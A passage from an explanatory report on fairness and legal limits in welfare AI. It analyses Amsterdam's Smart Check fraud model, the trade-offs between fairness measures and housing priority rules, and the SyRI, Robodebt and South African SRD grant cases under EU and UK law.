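A system could also reflect different people's values at different times. Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2024), in *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time*, give the example of an assistant that books dinners for five friends with different tastes. No single restaurant satisfies everyone, but a series of ten bookings can. This would work for an agency that awards monthly grants to districts, because a district that loses in May can win in June. The approach would not work for individual claims, because someone whom the office refuses in a month when it follows taxpayers' preferences gains nothing if it follows claimants' preferences the next month.

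A budget is easier to divide among people who disagree than a rule is. *Komitee Equal Shares* (Yang and Scheurer, 2025) describes the method that 38 residents of Winterthur, Switzerland, used to divide about 379,000 Swiss francs between 43 cultural projects. Each resident got an equal virtual budget, and groups that judged projects against agreed aims got further budgets. A project received money only if its supporters could jointly afford it, so a minority could fund some projects without winning a majority. Each project also got a receipt showing where its support came from. A benefits agency could divide an outreach budget this way, but it can't divide a fraud threshold among claimants.

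### Letting claimants choose a route

Conitzer and colleagues suggest that people who disagree might sometimes be better off with separate AI systems, though they note that a national government may want a single system for everyone.

A benefits office could let each claimant choose whether staff or the AI decides their claim, under the same entitlement rules. The office would then not have to decide for claimants how to weigh speed against accuracy. This respects differences among claimants that an average of their opinions hides.

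Letting each applicant choose between the AI and a caseworker works only if one person's choice has little effect on others. If 600 of 1,000 applicants choose the AI, the staff queue should shorten, which helps the other 400. But if the office then dismisses most of its caseworkers, the wait could return to eight weeks or more, and people who wanted a human decision would lose out because of other people's choices. The office would therefore need to promise a maximum wait for both routes. Taxpayers would also have a say in whether to pay for two systems.

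Letting applicants choose also fails for fraud checks, since dishonest applicants would pick the route less likely to catch them. The office still needs a default for people who don't choose, who may include those least able to judge the risks. The mixed process would be a sensible default, because it rejects nobody staff would have paid.

### Working out the weights behind an existing policy

Officials' choices reveal something about their priorities. In the poll, the AI scores 2 points higher than the mixed process among non-claimants and 3 points lower among claimants. An agency that goes by weighted averages would therefore pick the AI if it gave claimants less than 40% of the weight, and the mixed process if it gave them more. An outsider who sees enough of these choices can estimate the weights.

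Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2022), in *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value*, did this for PROGRESA, a Mexican anti-poverty programme that began in 1997. It paid poor households an average of 197 pesos a month, about $20 at the time, if they attended regular medical appointments or sent their children to school. Officials used a poverty score to decide which households qualified.

A household might rank highly because officials care more about people like them or because the money would help them more. To separate the two, Björkegren and colleagues used the programme's staggered launch. Officials had randomly chosen 320 of 506 villages to start in 1998, and the other 186 waited until 2000. By comparing the villages, the researchers estimated how much each type of household gained in consumption, children's health and school attendance. They then looked for the weights that best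 explained the official ranking, using a model in which

value of helping a household = weight × (gain in consumption + a × gain in schooling + b × gain in health + C)

Here a and b are the values of schooling and health relative to consumption, and C is the value of providing the programme regardless of its measured effects.

PROGRESA implicitly gave indigenous households less weight than other households, even though it ranked them about 47% higher than otherwise similar households. They gained so much more from the money that their ranking implied a weight about 12% lower (margin of error roughly 4% to 19% lower). Equal weights would have given them much higher priority than they received.

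The ranking also put more weight on larger households (about 6% for each extra person) and on poorer ones. The implied values of health and schooling were too uncertain to say much about. A poverty score that the government introduced in 2003 gave indigenous households about the same weight as others.

In 2021, Björkegren and colleagues asked 315 Mexican residents how they would prioritise households. The weights implied by their answers were broadly similar to those behind the original programme, and were compatible with equal weights for indigenous households. This is somewhat reassuring about the policy, but the respondents were computer users on an online panel, surveyed more than 20 years after the programme began.

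Mexican officials designed the score to identify poor households, and they couldn't have known the outcome of a trial that hadn't happened yet, so the results don't show that they cared less about indigenous people. Björkegren and colleagues say that implied weights can differ from policymakers' real preferences when policymakers are mistaken about who benefits. In that case, officials can use the weights to see that a policy doesn't match their values.

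The estimates also depend on how the researchers valued benefits. They assumed that benefits outside their three outcomes had no value, and they counted a 10% rise in consumption as equally valuable to a poor household and a richer one. Counting each extra peso equally could have produced different weights.

The same method could test whether a welfare AI system gives claimants the weight an agency promised them. This would require a large trial that included people the system would normally turn away, since otherwise nobody could tell how much they would have gained.

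## Deciding which errors the system makes and who bears them

A group can get all the weight an agency promised it and still suffer most of the system's mistakes. Amsterdam tried harder than most cities to spread mistakes fairly when it built Smart Check, a welfare AI system for choosing which benefit applications to investigate. Journalists from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw got unusual access to the system and told its story in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains the statistics.

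### What Smart Check was supposed to do

When someone in Amsterdam applies for social assistance, a caseworker reads the application and, if it seems doubtful, sends it to investigators. They can demand bank records, summon the applicant and sometimes visit the applicant's home unannounced. Payment may be late while they investigate. According to figures from Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser to the city, investigators find nothing wrong in more than half of these cases.

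In 2019, the city began designing software to do the caseworker's first review. It wanted to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of the cases it investigated, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. It projected that the software would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people from facing debt collection. It also wanted to avoid repeating a national scandal in which the Dutch government used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

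Smart Check calculated a risk score from 15 features of each application, such as the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid features, such as postcodes, that could indirectly reveal ethnic background. They chose a type of model that lets staff see which features raised a score. Smart Check flagged every application that scored above 0.56.

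A flag alone did not stop anyone's benefit. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's public description of the system in the Algorithm Register, one employee would check whether the application needed investigating, a second would investigate it, and a third would make the decision.

The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, more than half of them labeled "investigation worthy". Caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. Suspicious cases were therefore much more common in the training data than they would be in use, which makes it hard to predict how many people a threshold of 0.56 will flag.

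### The Participation Council's advice

Amsterdam's Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 people including benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups, advised the city on welfare. The Smart Check team presented its plans to the council in late 2021 and answered questions at later meetings. In March 2022, the council advised the city to stop the project.

Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, lists the council's reasons. The council thought that treating a person's year of birth as a sign of fraud was discriminatory, and it objected to the city using algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control. It also thought the system used too much personal data to find too few problems. The council wrote that only around 3% of applications were fraudulent and that using the algorithm was therefore "disproportionate".

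The city removed age and some other variables, took more care to show that it was using personal data responsibly, and carried on. Its data protection officer and the consulting firm Deloitte had approved the project. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the council would ever have supported Smart Check, because its members felt too strongly about the benefits system. Anke van der Vliet, a council member, said that "everyone was against it."

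Removing a variable answers the objection about age, but not the objection that the scoring is disproportionate. If 30 of every 1,000 applications are fraudulent, the system scores 970 honest people to find them. Most of those people will never hear from an investigator, so a count of wrongful flags leaves them out. Spreading the flags more evenly won't satisfy someone who objects to the scoring itself. The city could reasonably have disagreed with the council, since caseworkers also read every application. But that was a political question, and the elected city council learned of the project only in March 2023, after years of work.

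### Four measures of the same model

The city first tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, about 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

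"More likely to wrongly flag" can mean several things, though. Suppose we call an application doubtful if it really was worth investigating, and sound if it wasn't. The percentages that Lighthouse Reports published for the original model imply these results for every 1,000 applicants in each group:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Doubtful and flagged (true positives, TP) | 209 | 354 |
| Sound but flagged (false positives, FP) | 137 | 177 |
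| Doubtful but missed (false negatives, FN) | 261 | 243 |
| Sound and left alone (true negatives, TN) | 393 | 226 |

Each of the four measures below compares a different part of that table.

| Measure | Formula | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | (TP + FP) / everyone | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False discovery rate | FP / (TP + FP) | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| False positive share | FP / everyone | 13.70% | 17.68% |
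| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 25.86% | 43.88% |

The share of applicants flagged matters most to people who worry that officials treat a whole community as suspects. This share includes correct flags as well as wrongful ones, since people in a neighbourhood where half the applicants are investigated may feel persecuted even if investigators often find something. Cheng and colleagues asked about equality on this measure, known as statistical parity, in their interviews.

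The false discovery rate is the share of flags that turn out to be wrong. Investigators and taxpayers care about it because each wrong flag wastes staff time. It also matters to people who think a flag should be equally likely to be right whoever receives it. On this measure the model did worse for Dutch applicants, since 40% of their flags were wrong, compared with 33% for non-Dutch applicants.

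The false positive share is the number of wrongful flags divided by everyone in the group. It reflects a concern with how much unnecessary investigation each group faces. The false positive rate divides the same number by only the people in the group with sound applications. An applicant who filled in everything correctly would probably care most about this rate, because it is their chance of being wrongly flagged. That chance was 44% for a non-Dutch applicant and 26% for a Dutch one.

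Amsterdam chose to equalise the false positive share because it wanted to spread the harm of needless investigations evenly. It rejected the false discovery rate as too narrowly focused on efficiency.

The false positive share is also easier to calculate, because an agency only has to re-examine the applications the system flagged. To calculate the false positive rate, it also needs to know how many of the other applications were sound. Weerts (2026), in *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, a report for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, warns that nobody can estimate that rate reliably if outcomes are known only for the people officials chose to check.

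But equal false positive shares don't give people with sound applications equal protection when the groups' base rates differ. The base rate is the share of a group that really has the feature the model predicts, here a doubtful application. In these figures it is about 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for non-Dutch applicants. Suppose the city had wrongly flagged exactly 15% of all applicants in each group. Those flags would fall only on people with sound applications, who make up about 53% of the Dutch group and 40% of the non-Dutch group. A person with a sound application would then have a 28% chance of being flagged if they were Dutch and a 37% chance if they weren't.

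This matters much less when few applications are doubtful. With base rates of 3% and 5%, the two chances would be 15.5% and 15.8%. The published base rates are so high that the figures probably come from a set of cases like the training data. They are therefore more useful for understanding how the measures behave than for estimating the risk to an ordinary applicant.

The model missed 56% of the doubtful applications from Dutch applicants and 41% of those from non-Dutch applicants, but none of the four measures counts these errors. They cost taxpayers money. They can also hurt applicants, because the city may later demand the money back. Keeping people out of debt was one of the city's reasons for building Smart Check.

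### Why the measures conflict

A better model could improve several of these measures at once, but it usually can't make all of them equal. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed why in a 2017 study of software that predicts reoffending.

The argument has three steps. It uses the base rate (p), the false discovery rate (FDR) and the share of doubtful applications that the model misses (FNR).

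1. Out of N applicants, pN have doubtful applications. The model catches a share (1 − FNR) of them, so the number of correct flags is pN × (1 − FNR).
2. For every correct flag there are FDR/(1 − FDR) wrongful ones. If a third of flags are wrong, for example, there is one wrongful flag for every two correct ones.
3. The false positive rate is the number of wrongful flags divided by the number of sound applications, which is (1 − p)N.

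Putting these together gives

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × FDR/(1 − FDR) × (1 − FNR)

For Dutch applicants the three parts are 0.89, 0.66 and 0.44, which multiply to 26%. For non-Dutch applicants they are 1.48, 0.50 and 0.59, which multiply to 44%.

The first part depends only on the base rate. If two groups have different base rates, and the model has the same false discovery rate and misses the same share of doubtful applications in both, their false positive rates must differ. The only exceptions are a model whose flags are never wrong and one that catches no doubtful applications.

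Suppose that, in each group, a new model catches 60% of doubtful applications and a third of its flags are wrong. Out of 1,000 Dutch applicants, 470 have doubtful applications. The model catches 282 of them and wrongly flags 141 of the other 530 people, or 27%. Out of 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, 600 have doubtful applications. The model catches 360 and wrongly flags 180 of the other 400, or 45%.

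The city could bring that 45% down to 27%, but only by giving up one of the other two equalities. It could make flags more reliable for non-Dutch applicants, so that only 23% of those flags were wrong. That would require better information about this group, and a flag would then mean something different for each group. Or it could keep the flags equally reliable and catch only 35% of the doubtful applications from non-Dutch people, while still catching 60% of those from Dutch people. Taxpayers and Dutch applicants might object to that.

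The identity rules out equality on all measures at once but allows progress on several, so Lighthouse Reports goes too far in writing that reducing bias on one measure will "always" increase it on another. Weerts separates two causes of unequal error rates. One is a difference in base rates, which produces more false positives in the group with the higher rate if both groups face the same threshold. The other is that the model predicts less well for one group, perhaps because it has too little data about them. Collecting better data can reduce this second problem without making anyone worse off, so an agency should check for poor prediction before concluding that it faces a hard choice.

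### When the labels may be wrong

All these calculations assume that someone knows which applications were really doubtful. Amsterdam took its labels from past investigations and admitted that the labelling was open to subjective interpretation. If investigators were quicker to find fault with non-Dutch applicants, some of the 354 "correct" flags in that group were wrongful.

If just 34 of those 354 flags were wrong and the Dutch labels were all right, the false discovery rate for non-Dutch applicants would rise from 33% to just above the Dutch rate of 40%. The model would then seem to favour Dutch applicants on the one measure where it had seemed to favour non-Dutch applicants. The true base rate for non-Dutch applicants would also be lower than 60%, so the labels themselves would cause part of the conflict between the measures.

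Some evidence counts against this suspicion. When the city tested its caseworkers for bias, they were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch people and women, the opposite of the model's pattern. But that test also relied on officials to say which flags were wrong. Elsewhere in the Netherlands, staff who selected students by hand for home visits chose those with a non-European migration background six times as often as other students, according to an audit that Weerts cites. Weerts also points out that a dataset can't show whether a difference between groups is real or a product of how officials collected the data. To tell which it is, somebody has to find out how the officials made each judgement.

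The best remedy is to investigate a random sample of applications, including ones that look fine. Weerts interviewed 14 data professionals from Dutch public or semi-public organisations, who described several obstacles to this. Inspectors feel that checking an obviously sound case is pointless, and if real errors are rare, the sample has to be very large. If 3% of applications are fraudulent, a random sample of 1,000 will contain only about 30 frauds, too few to compare many groups. These obstacles are real, but without such a sample an agency can equalise its error rates perfectly and still treat one group unfairly.

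### Reweighting the data

The team knew the project would be cancelled if they couldn't correct the bias, so they used a method called reweighting, which leaves the records unchanged but makes some count for more during training.

In an invented example, the training data contains 100 Western and 100 non-Western applicants, and investigators labelled 40 of the first group and 60 of the second as doubtful. The model isn't given nationality, but it will learn to treat any feature that is more common among non-Western applicants as a warning sign. To prevent this, the designers can give doubtful Western cases and sound non-Western cases a weight of 1.25, and all other cases a weight of 0.83. Each group then has 50 doubtful and 50 sound cases by weight, so the model is less likely to treat features linked to nationality as warning signs.

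Amsterdam's weights followed this pattern. After the city applied them, the model wrongly flagged almost the same share of Western and non-Western applicants, and internal tests suggested that it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

Other gaps persisted or worsened. The city did not try to correct the bias against men. The difference in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew substantially. Full-time parents had already been more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and reweighting widened that gap too. The city told the journalists that its bias analysis had not covered whether applicants had children.

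Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned about this kind of problem. A model that is fair to migrants overall may still be unfair to migrant women, and one that is fair to migrant women may be unfair to those in certain postcodes. There are always more combinations to check, and each contains fewer people, which makes bias harder to detect.

Whether reweighting was right depends on why the groups differed. If past investigators had been unfair to non-Western applicants, the new weights helped undo the damage. But if those applicants did submit more doubtful applications, perhaps because the forms are harder for people who speak little Dutch, the model learned a false pattern from the weights and would miss more of their errors. Weerts criticises standard methods for reducing bias because they shrink a gap regardless of its cause. If the forms were the problem,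 making them clearer might have been better than any change to the model.

### The pilot

In 2023, the city piloted the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applicants. Accounts of the pilot differ, even on when it ran. Lighthouse Reports gives the dates as June to August, the Algorithm Register as April to July, and Openresearch.amsterdam as April to August.

The more important disagreement is about performance. Openresearch.amsterdam reports that the model "appeared to perform better than the old method" and produced fewer false positives. Lighthouse Reports found that the number of investigations rose, while the chance that an investigation would find something barely changed. Both can't be right if they are comparing the same things, because more investigations with nearly the same success rate mean more wrongful flags. The journalists' account is better supported because they published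 their data and code, while the city's summary gives no figures. However, they had to rely on the city to run their tests because privacy law prevented it from sharing individual records.

It is also unclear whether caseworkers still screened applications while the model was in use. The Pulitzer Center says that a caseworker reviewed each application alongside the model, but Lighthouse Reports says that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening. If it did, any comparison with caseworkers has to use results from an earlier period, when the applicants may have been different.

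Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold was too low, which would explain the extra investigations. More than half of the training cases were doubtful, so ordinary applicants may have reached a score of 0.56 far too easily. The city could have fixed that by raising the threshold.

The bias had reversed, which was harder to explain. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. The city described its own analysis of bias as inconclusive, which is compatible with these results because the pilot covered only 1,600 applications. Suppose half the applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the 800 men and 98 of the 800 women. Even if the model were equally likely to wrongly flag men and women, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 15% of the time. If it had wrongly flagged twice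 as many people in each group, that figure would be below 4%. The reversal may well have been real, but a pilot of this size was unlikely to prove that the model was fair.

De Koning and others wanted perhaps another 12 months to test and improve the system. In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot because the city could not be certain of preventing discrimination. The city council agreed the following April. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

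Openresearch.amsterdam says that citizens played a crucial role in the system's development and that the city council's concerns reflected those of the Participation Council. The Participation Council got variables removed, but the city took another 20 months to follow its main advice, and only after the pilot's results came in.

### What replaced the model

Amsterdam went back to caseworkers, although its own analysis had found them biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, found this troubling because it let the city avoid dealing with the bias in its existing process. The city promised a report on human bias but postponed it several times.

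Berkers has a point, because rejecting a biased model doesn't help anyone if the alternative is worse. A fair comparison would measure the model's errors and the caseworkers' errors in the same way, on the same applications. But there are reasons to hold software to a higher standard. A model repeats the same mistake on every application in the city, whereas mistakes vary between caseworkers. Henk Kroon, who helps benefit recipients in Amsterdam, also fears that officials will hide behind "digital walls", which would make errors harder to correct.

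Welfare agencies could also stop predicting. *Principes voor profilering* (Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme, 2026), a report by the Dutch state commission against discrimination and racism, calls on the government to end data-driven profiling and either check people at random or check everyone. Amsterdam visited every applicant's home until 2007.

Random checks give every applicant the same chance of being checked, so they equalise the false positive rate and the share flagged without any statistical adjustment. They don't equalise the false discovery rate, because checks on a group with fewer errors more often find nothing. The bigger drawback is waste, since if 3% of applications are fraudulent, about 97 of every 100 random fraud checks will bother an honest person. That might be acceptable for a request to upload one more document, but it is much harder to justify for a home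 visit. An agency that keeps its model could also check a small random sample, which would give it the reliable labels that Amsterdam lacked.

De Zwart suggested using the technology instead to find people who are entitled to social assistance but don't apply. The worst error would then be a false negative, because someone the system misses may go without income for years, while someone it contacts by mistake loses a few minutes. Weerts gives a similar example in which the agency mainly wants the false negative rate to be equal across nationalities. An agency therefore can't choose a fairness measure until it has decided what a flag will lead to.

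### Ranking people when there isn't enough help

Moon and Guha's two rules are strict ranking and fixed shares. When a housing service has too few places, the choice between them determines who bears the loss.

Suppose 40 people have high need and 60 have lower need. Under weighted shares, the high-need group gets 60% of the places and the lower-need group gets 40%. The table shows each person's chance of a place with 50 places and after a cut to 40.

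| | High need, 50 places | Lower need, 50 places | High need, 40 places | Lower need, 40 places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict priority | 100% | 17% | 100% | 0% |
| Weighted shares (60/40) | 75% | 33% | 60% | 27% |

The lower-need group bears the entire cut under strict priority. Under weighted shares, it loses four places and the high-need group loses six.

How unequal this looks depends on the measure, as it did with Smart Check. Moon and Guha compare the difference between two groups' chances with the ratio between them. Under strict priority, a high-need person has six times the chance of a lower-need person when there are 50 places. The ratio rises to 12 with 45 places and 60 with 41, and it is undefined with 40 because the lower-need person has no chance. The difference grows much less, from 83 percentage points with 50 places to 100 with 40. Under weighted shares, the same cut in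 places leaves the ratio at 2.25 and shrinks the difference from 42 points to 33.

Moon and Guha argue that officials tend to look at differences, while people waiting for help may feel the ratio more. That is plausible, but they didn't ask anyone. A person whose chance falls from 33% to 27% under weighted shares is worse off even though the ratio hasn't changed. The ratio also doesn't show who goes without. With 40 places, weighted shares leave 16 high-need people without a home while 16 lower-need people get one.

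The best argument for weighted shares is that assessments are unreliable. Suppose the service wrongly puts a high-need person in the lower-need group. With 50 places, that mistake cuts their chance of getting one from 100% to 17% under strict priority, but only from 75% to 33% under weighted shares. After the cut to 40 places, the same mistake leaves them with no chance under strict priority. Scarcity therefore makes misclassification more harmful under strict priority, just when the service is least able to correct it. A service that can identify urgent cases accurately has good reason to put them first, but one that relies on a rough questionnaire should be more cautious.

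The rules also respond differently when demand changes. If five more high-need people arrive while there are 50 places, strict priority still houses all 45 high-need people, and the lower-need group's chance of a place halves to 8%. Under weighted shares, only the high-need group's chance falls, from 75% to 67%. Weighted shares can waste places when there are plenty. With 80 places, the high-need group would be due 48 for its original 40 members. A sensible service would give the other eight to the lower-need group, although Moon and Guha's simplified model leaves them empty.

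Either rule can also favour a group that it never mentions, much as Smart Check treated nationalities differently without using nationality. Moon and Guha used shelter data from a large North American city to imagine a policy of housing families before single adults. Refugees were more likely than other people to be in families. With enough housing for 5% of the shelter population, strict priority would house 5.5% of refugees and 4.4% of everyone else, making a refugee's chance about 26% higher. Giving families 70% of the places and single adults 30% would halve that advantage to 13%. A single adult who isn't a refugee could easily see the gap of about one percentage point under strict priority as favouritism, even if it might look too small for an official to worry about. The service would need to explain that the gap came from putting families first.

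## Setting legal limits and keeping decisions open to challenge

A housing service with too few homes can choose between strict priority and weighted shares because the law doesn't usually promise anyone a particular home. But for most cash benefits, Parliament sets the conditions, and everyone who meets them is entitled to the money.

That entitlement limits what can be decided by people's preferences. Suppose 90% of the public would accept the invented office's AI process, which pays most applicants four weeks sooner but wrongly refuses 50 people whom staff would have paid. Those 50 still meet the legal conditions, and the office can't lawfully refuse them just because other people wanted faster decisions. If the public wants to spend less, it can ask Parliament to cut the benefit or tighten the conditions. That change would be visible to everyone and apply equally to people in the same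 position. Tolerating mistakes could save the same amount, but the money would come from whichever applicants the system happened to refuse wrongly.

Every benefits office makes mistakes, so a right to a benefit can't guarantee error-free decisions. But an agency shouldn't adopt a process that it knows will refuse entitled people and leave them no realistic way to correct the mistake. Stakeholders' preferences can decide among the processes that meet this requirement.

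### Delay and human error

Slow decisions also deny people what they are owed. In Missouri, people applying for SNAP had to phone a call centre for a compulsory interview. Some called ten to twenty times without getting through, and callers gave up on 32% of the calls that reached the interview queue. Nearly half of all refusals were for procedural reasons such as a missed interview. *Due Process on Hold* explains that the judge in *Holmes v. Knodell* found a breach of due process, the constitutional duty to follow fair procedures before taking away something a person is owed. The problem was that applicants couldn't reach anyone, not that an algorithm had wrongly judged them ineligible.

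Rights therefore set two minimum standards, a correct decision and a prompt one, and don't automatically favour the staff process over the AI process. If the law gave the invented office six weeks to decide, the staff process would miss the deadline for everyone, while the AI process would meet it but refuse 50 more entitled people. The mixed process would meet the deadline without those extra refusals. An office that couldn't use a mixed process could pay people provisionally while it checked their claims, which would shift much of the risk from claimants to the public.

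The other reply is that staff make mistakes too. Official error in Britain left claimants £1.2 billion short in 2024-25, according to Beyond the Vote's (2026) summary of a parliamentary committee's report, and DWP has not published an analysis of the causes. The committee thought the department's plans focused too little on its own mistakes, as Civil Service World's *DWP urged to target staff mistakes in fraud-and-error crackdown* reports. Banning AI would not help the claimants who were underpaid. If a program refused fewer entitled people than staff did, and its mistakes were as easy to correct, respect for claimants' rights would be a reason to use it.

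Both replies show that an agency has to meet the same standards whether it uses software or staff, and neither leaves false rejections to a popular vote.

### SyRI, a risk model that nobody could check

The Dutch government used a system called SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie) to look for fraud in benefits, allowances and taxes. It linked up to 17 categories of data from several public bodies and compared them with a risk model. If someone appeared suspicious, the system produced a risk report that officials could use for up to 20 months. Police and prosecutors could ask to be told about the report.

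Civil society groups, two individuals and a trade union federation challenged the law behind SyRI. The Hague District Court (2020) accepted that fraud was a serious problem and that the government was entitled to act against it. But Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, requires a fair balance between the public interest and the interests of the people affected.

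SyRI failed that test because its safeguards were too weak. The government said the system used a simple decision tree but refused to disclose the model, arguing that people would change their behaviour to avoid detection, so the judges couldn't tell whether the description was accurate. People had no right to be told that SyRI had processed their data or produced a report about them. The Hague District Court ruled that the legislation had no binding effect, according to its summary, *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*.

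The judges didn't need to find that SyRI had wrongly accused anyone. They also held that a risk report significantly affects a person's private life even if no investigation or penalty follows. This makes it harder for an agency to argue that a flag is harmless because a staff member makes the final decision.

### Robodebt, an average that created debts

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from 2015 to 2019 and looked for people who had been overpaid benefits. It compared the annual income employers reported to the tax office with the income people reported to the benefits agency each fortnight. If the figures didn't match and the person couldn't explain why, the system often spread the annual income evenly over the fortnights.

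Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then lost their job and claimed a benefit for the second half, correctly reporting no income. Averaging would spread their A$26,000 over the year's 26 fortnights, at A$1,000 each. They would seem to have hidden A$13,000 while claiming, and the agency would demand money they did not owe.

The law based the benefit on what people earned each fortnight, so average earnings couldn't prove a debt. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in 2023, found that officials had received legal advice in 2014 that the plan would need new legislation. They went ahead without the legislation. The scheme also left people to disprove the debts, sometimes by finding payslips several years old.

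Individual appeals didn't stop Robodebt. From 2017, members of an appeals tribunal repeatedly ruled that averaging could not establish a debt. The department didn't challenge those rulings in a higher court, where a loss would have been public and hard to ignore, and kept using averaging on other people. It conceded only in 2019, when a case reached the Federal Court. The government later refunded or cancelled more than A$1.7 billion in debts. The Royal Commission recommended that agencies explain in plain language when they automate decisions, give people a clear route to a review, and let independent experts examine the rules and algorithms. It also recommended a public body with the power to monitor and audit automated decisions.

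### South Africa, where any deposit counted as income

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 a month to adults with almost no income. The social security agency checked applicants against government databases and asked banks how much money had entered the applicants' accounts. If the total for the month was above R624, the agency refused the grant. It did not consider where the money came from, so someone whose sister sent R700 for a child's school uniform would have failed the check.

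The databases were often out of date. Researchers estimated in 2021 that this could lead the agency to reject 35% of eligible people, or about 4.5 million out of 13 million. People could apply only online. They could appeal but could not submit new evidence, so someone who first learned of the problem from the refusal could not explain the deposit.

The High Court ruled against the government in January 2025 in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*. Judge Twala (2025) agreed that public spending requires safeguards against fraud and waste, but held that they must be reasonable and can't be used to save money by excluding eligible people. The government had estimated that 18.3 million people were eligible but budgeted for about 10.5 million.

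Twala declared the regulations behind the bank and database checks invalid and limited "income" to regular earnings from work, business or investments. The order also opened the agency's offices to applicants and allowed new evidence on appeal. Between 10% and 15% of successful applicants were not being paid each month. Twala held that this was also unlawful, which supports the point that delay can deny a right. The judge ordered the government to plan increases to the grant but left the amount to ministers.

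The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. Damons (2026), in *South Africa*, reports that a lawyer for the government accepted that outdated records could wrongly exclude people, but argued that those people could appeal. About 15 million people were on the system, and the lawyer said that replacing automation with human intervention would cause "administrative paralysis". The judges asked why people who couldn't afford a phone should have to apply online.

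The worry about paralysis is reasonable if it means checking everyone by hand. At ten minutes per person per month, 15 million checks would take about 17,000 full-time staff. But the agency could keep automatic approvals and have staff look only at disputed refusals. About 6.5 million people on the system don't receive the grant. If a tenth of them disputed the decision each month, ten-minute checks would take roughly 700 staff. (The ten minutes and the tenth are invented, and difficult cases would take longer.)

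The groups challenging the government told the appeal judges that the databases wrongly excluded 33% of people and that the agency rejected 99% of appeals (Roberts, 2026, *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*). An appeal that allows no new evidence mostly repeats the first check and will usually give the same answer, so the high rejection rate is weak evidence that the original decisions were nearly always right.

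*Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026) reports that the court had still not ruled by 25 November 2026. South African law normally suspends an order during an appeal, so a win in the High Court doesn't bring immediate relief. The government has extended the grant until March 2028 and is waiting for the judgment before finalising a permanent replacement. The High Court did not hold that automation is always unlawful. Gaffley, writing for Wits University, makes the same point and argues that agencies should monitor automated decisions to make sure they comply with the constitution.

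### What European and British law requires

The EU's AI Act classifies a system as high-risk if public authorities use it to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, withdraw or reclaim them. Suppliers of such systems must manage risks, use suitable data, keep technical records, make human oversight possible and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy. Agencies must assign trained people to oversee the system, monitor how it works and tell people that they are subject to it. People seriously harmed by a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main reasons for the decision.

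Before first using such a system, a public agency must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. The assessment has to cover

- how, how often and for how long the agency will use the system
- which groups it is likely to affect, and how it could harm them
- who will oversee it
- what the agency will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain.

The agency sends the results to a regulator and puts a summary in an EU database. This is useful, but the agency assesses itself, and the Act sets no maximum rate of false rejections. Its preamble suggests involving representatives of affected groups where appropriate but doesn't require it.

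These duties don't fully apply yet. The Act set a start date of 2 August 2026 for high-risk systems of this kind, but EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone it to 2 December 2027. Older systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030. A ban on some forms of social scoring has applied since February 2025.

The Act also has gaps. An agency might argue that a model which only selects claims for a check doesn't assess eligibility. And the Act isn't meant to cover software that follows only rules written by people, so it would probably not have applied to Robodebt's averaging. South Africa's comparison of deposits with a fixed limit looks similar. Simple software can refuse as many people as a learned model, so an agency shouldn't skip the safeguards just because its software isn't AI.

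The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, applies whether or not software learns. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions include decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. Human involvement has to be meaningful to avoid the rule, so having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends isn't enough. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's highest court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another organisation relies heavily on it. The judges in the SyRI case left the Article 22 question open because they could decide whether the law respected the right to private life without answering it.

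Britain loosened its version of the GDPR in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations have more freedom to automate significant decisions, but they must tell people about these decisions and let them respond, contest the result and have a human intervene. Stricter rules apply to sensitive data such as health records.

Under the public sector equality duty in the Equality Act 2010, British agencies must also have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination and to advance equality between groups defined by characteristics such as age, disability, sex and race, which includes nationality. The duty concerns how an agency makes decisions and doesn't require equal results, but the agency does have to investigate possible discrimination. In 2020, the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached the duty because it had not done enough to find out whether its facial recognition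 software was biased by race or sex. A benefits agency likewise can't simply rely on a supplier's assurance that its software is unbiased.

### The UK department's models

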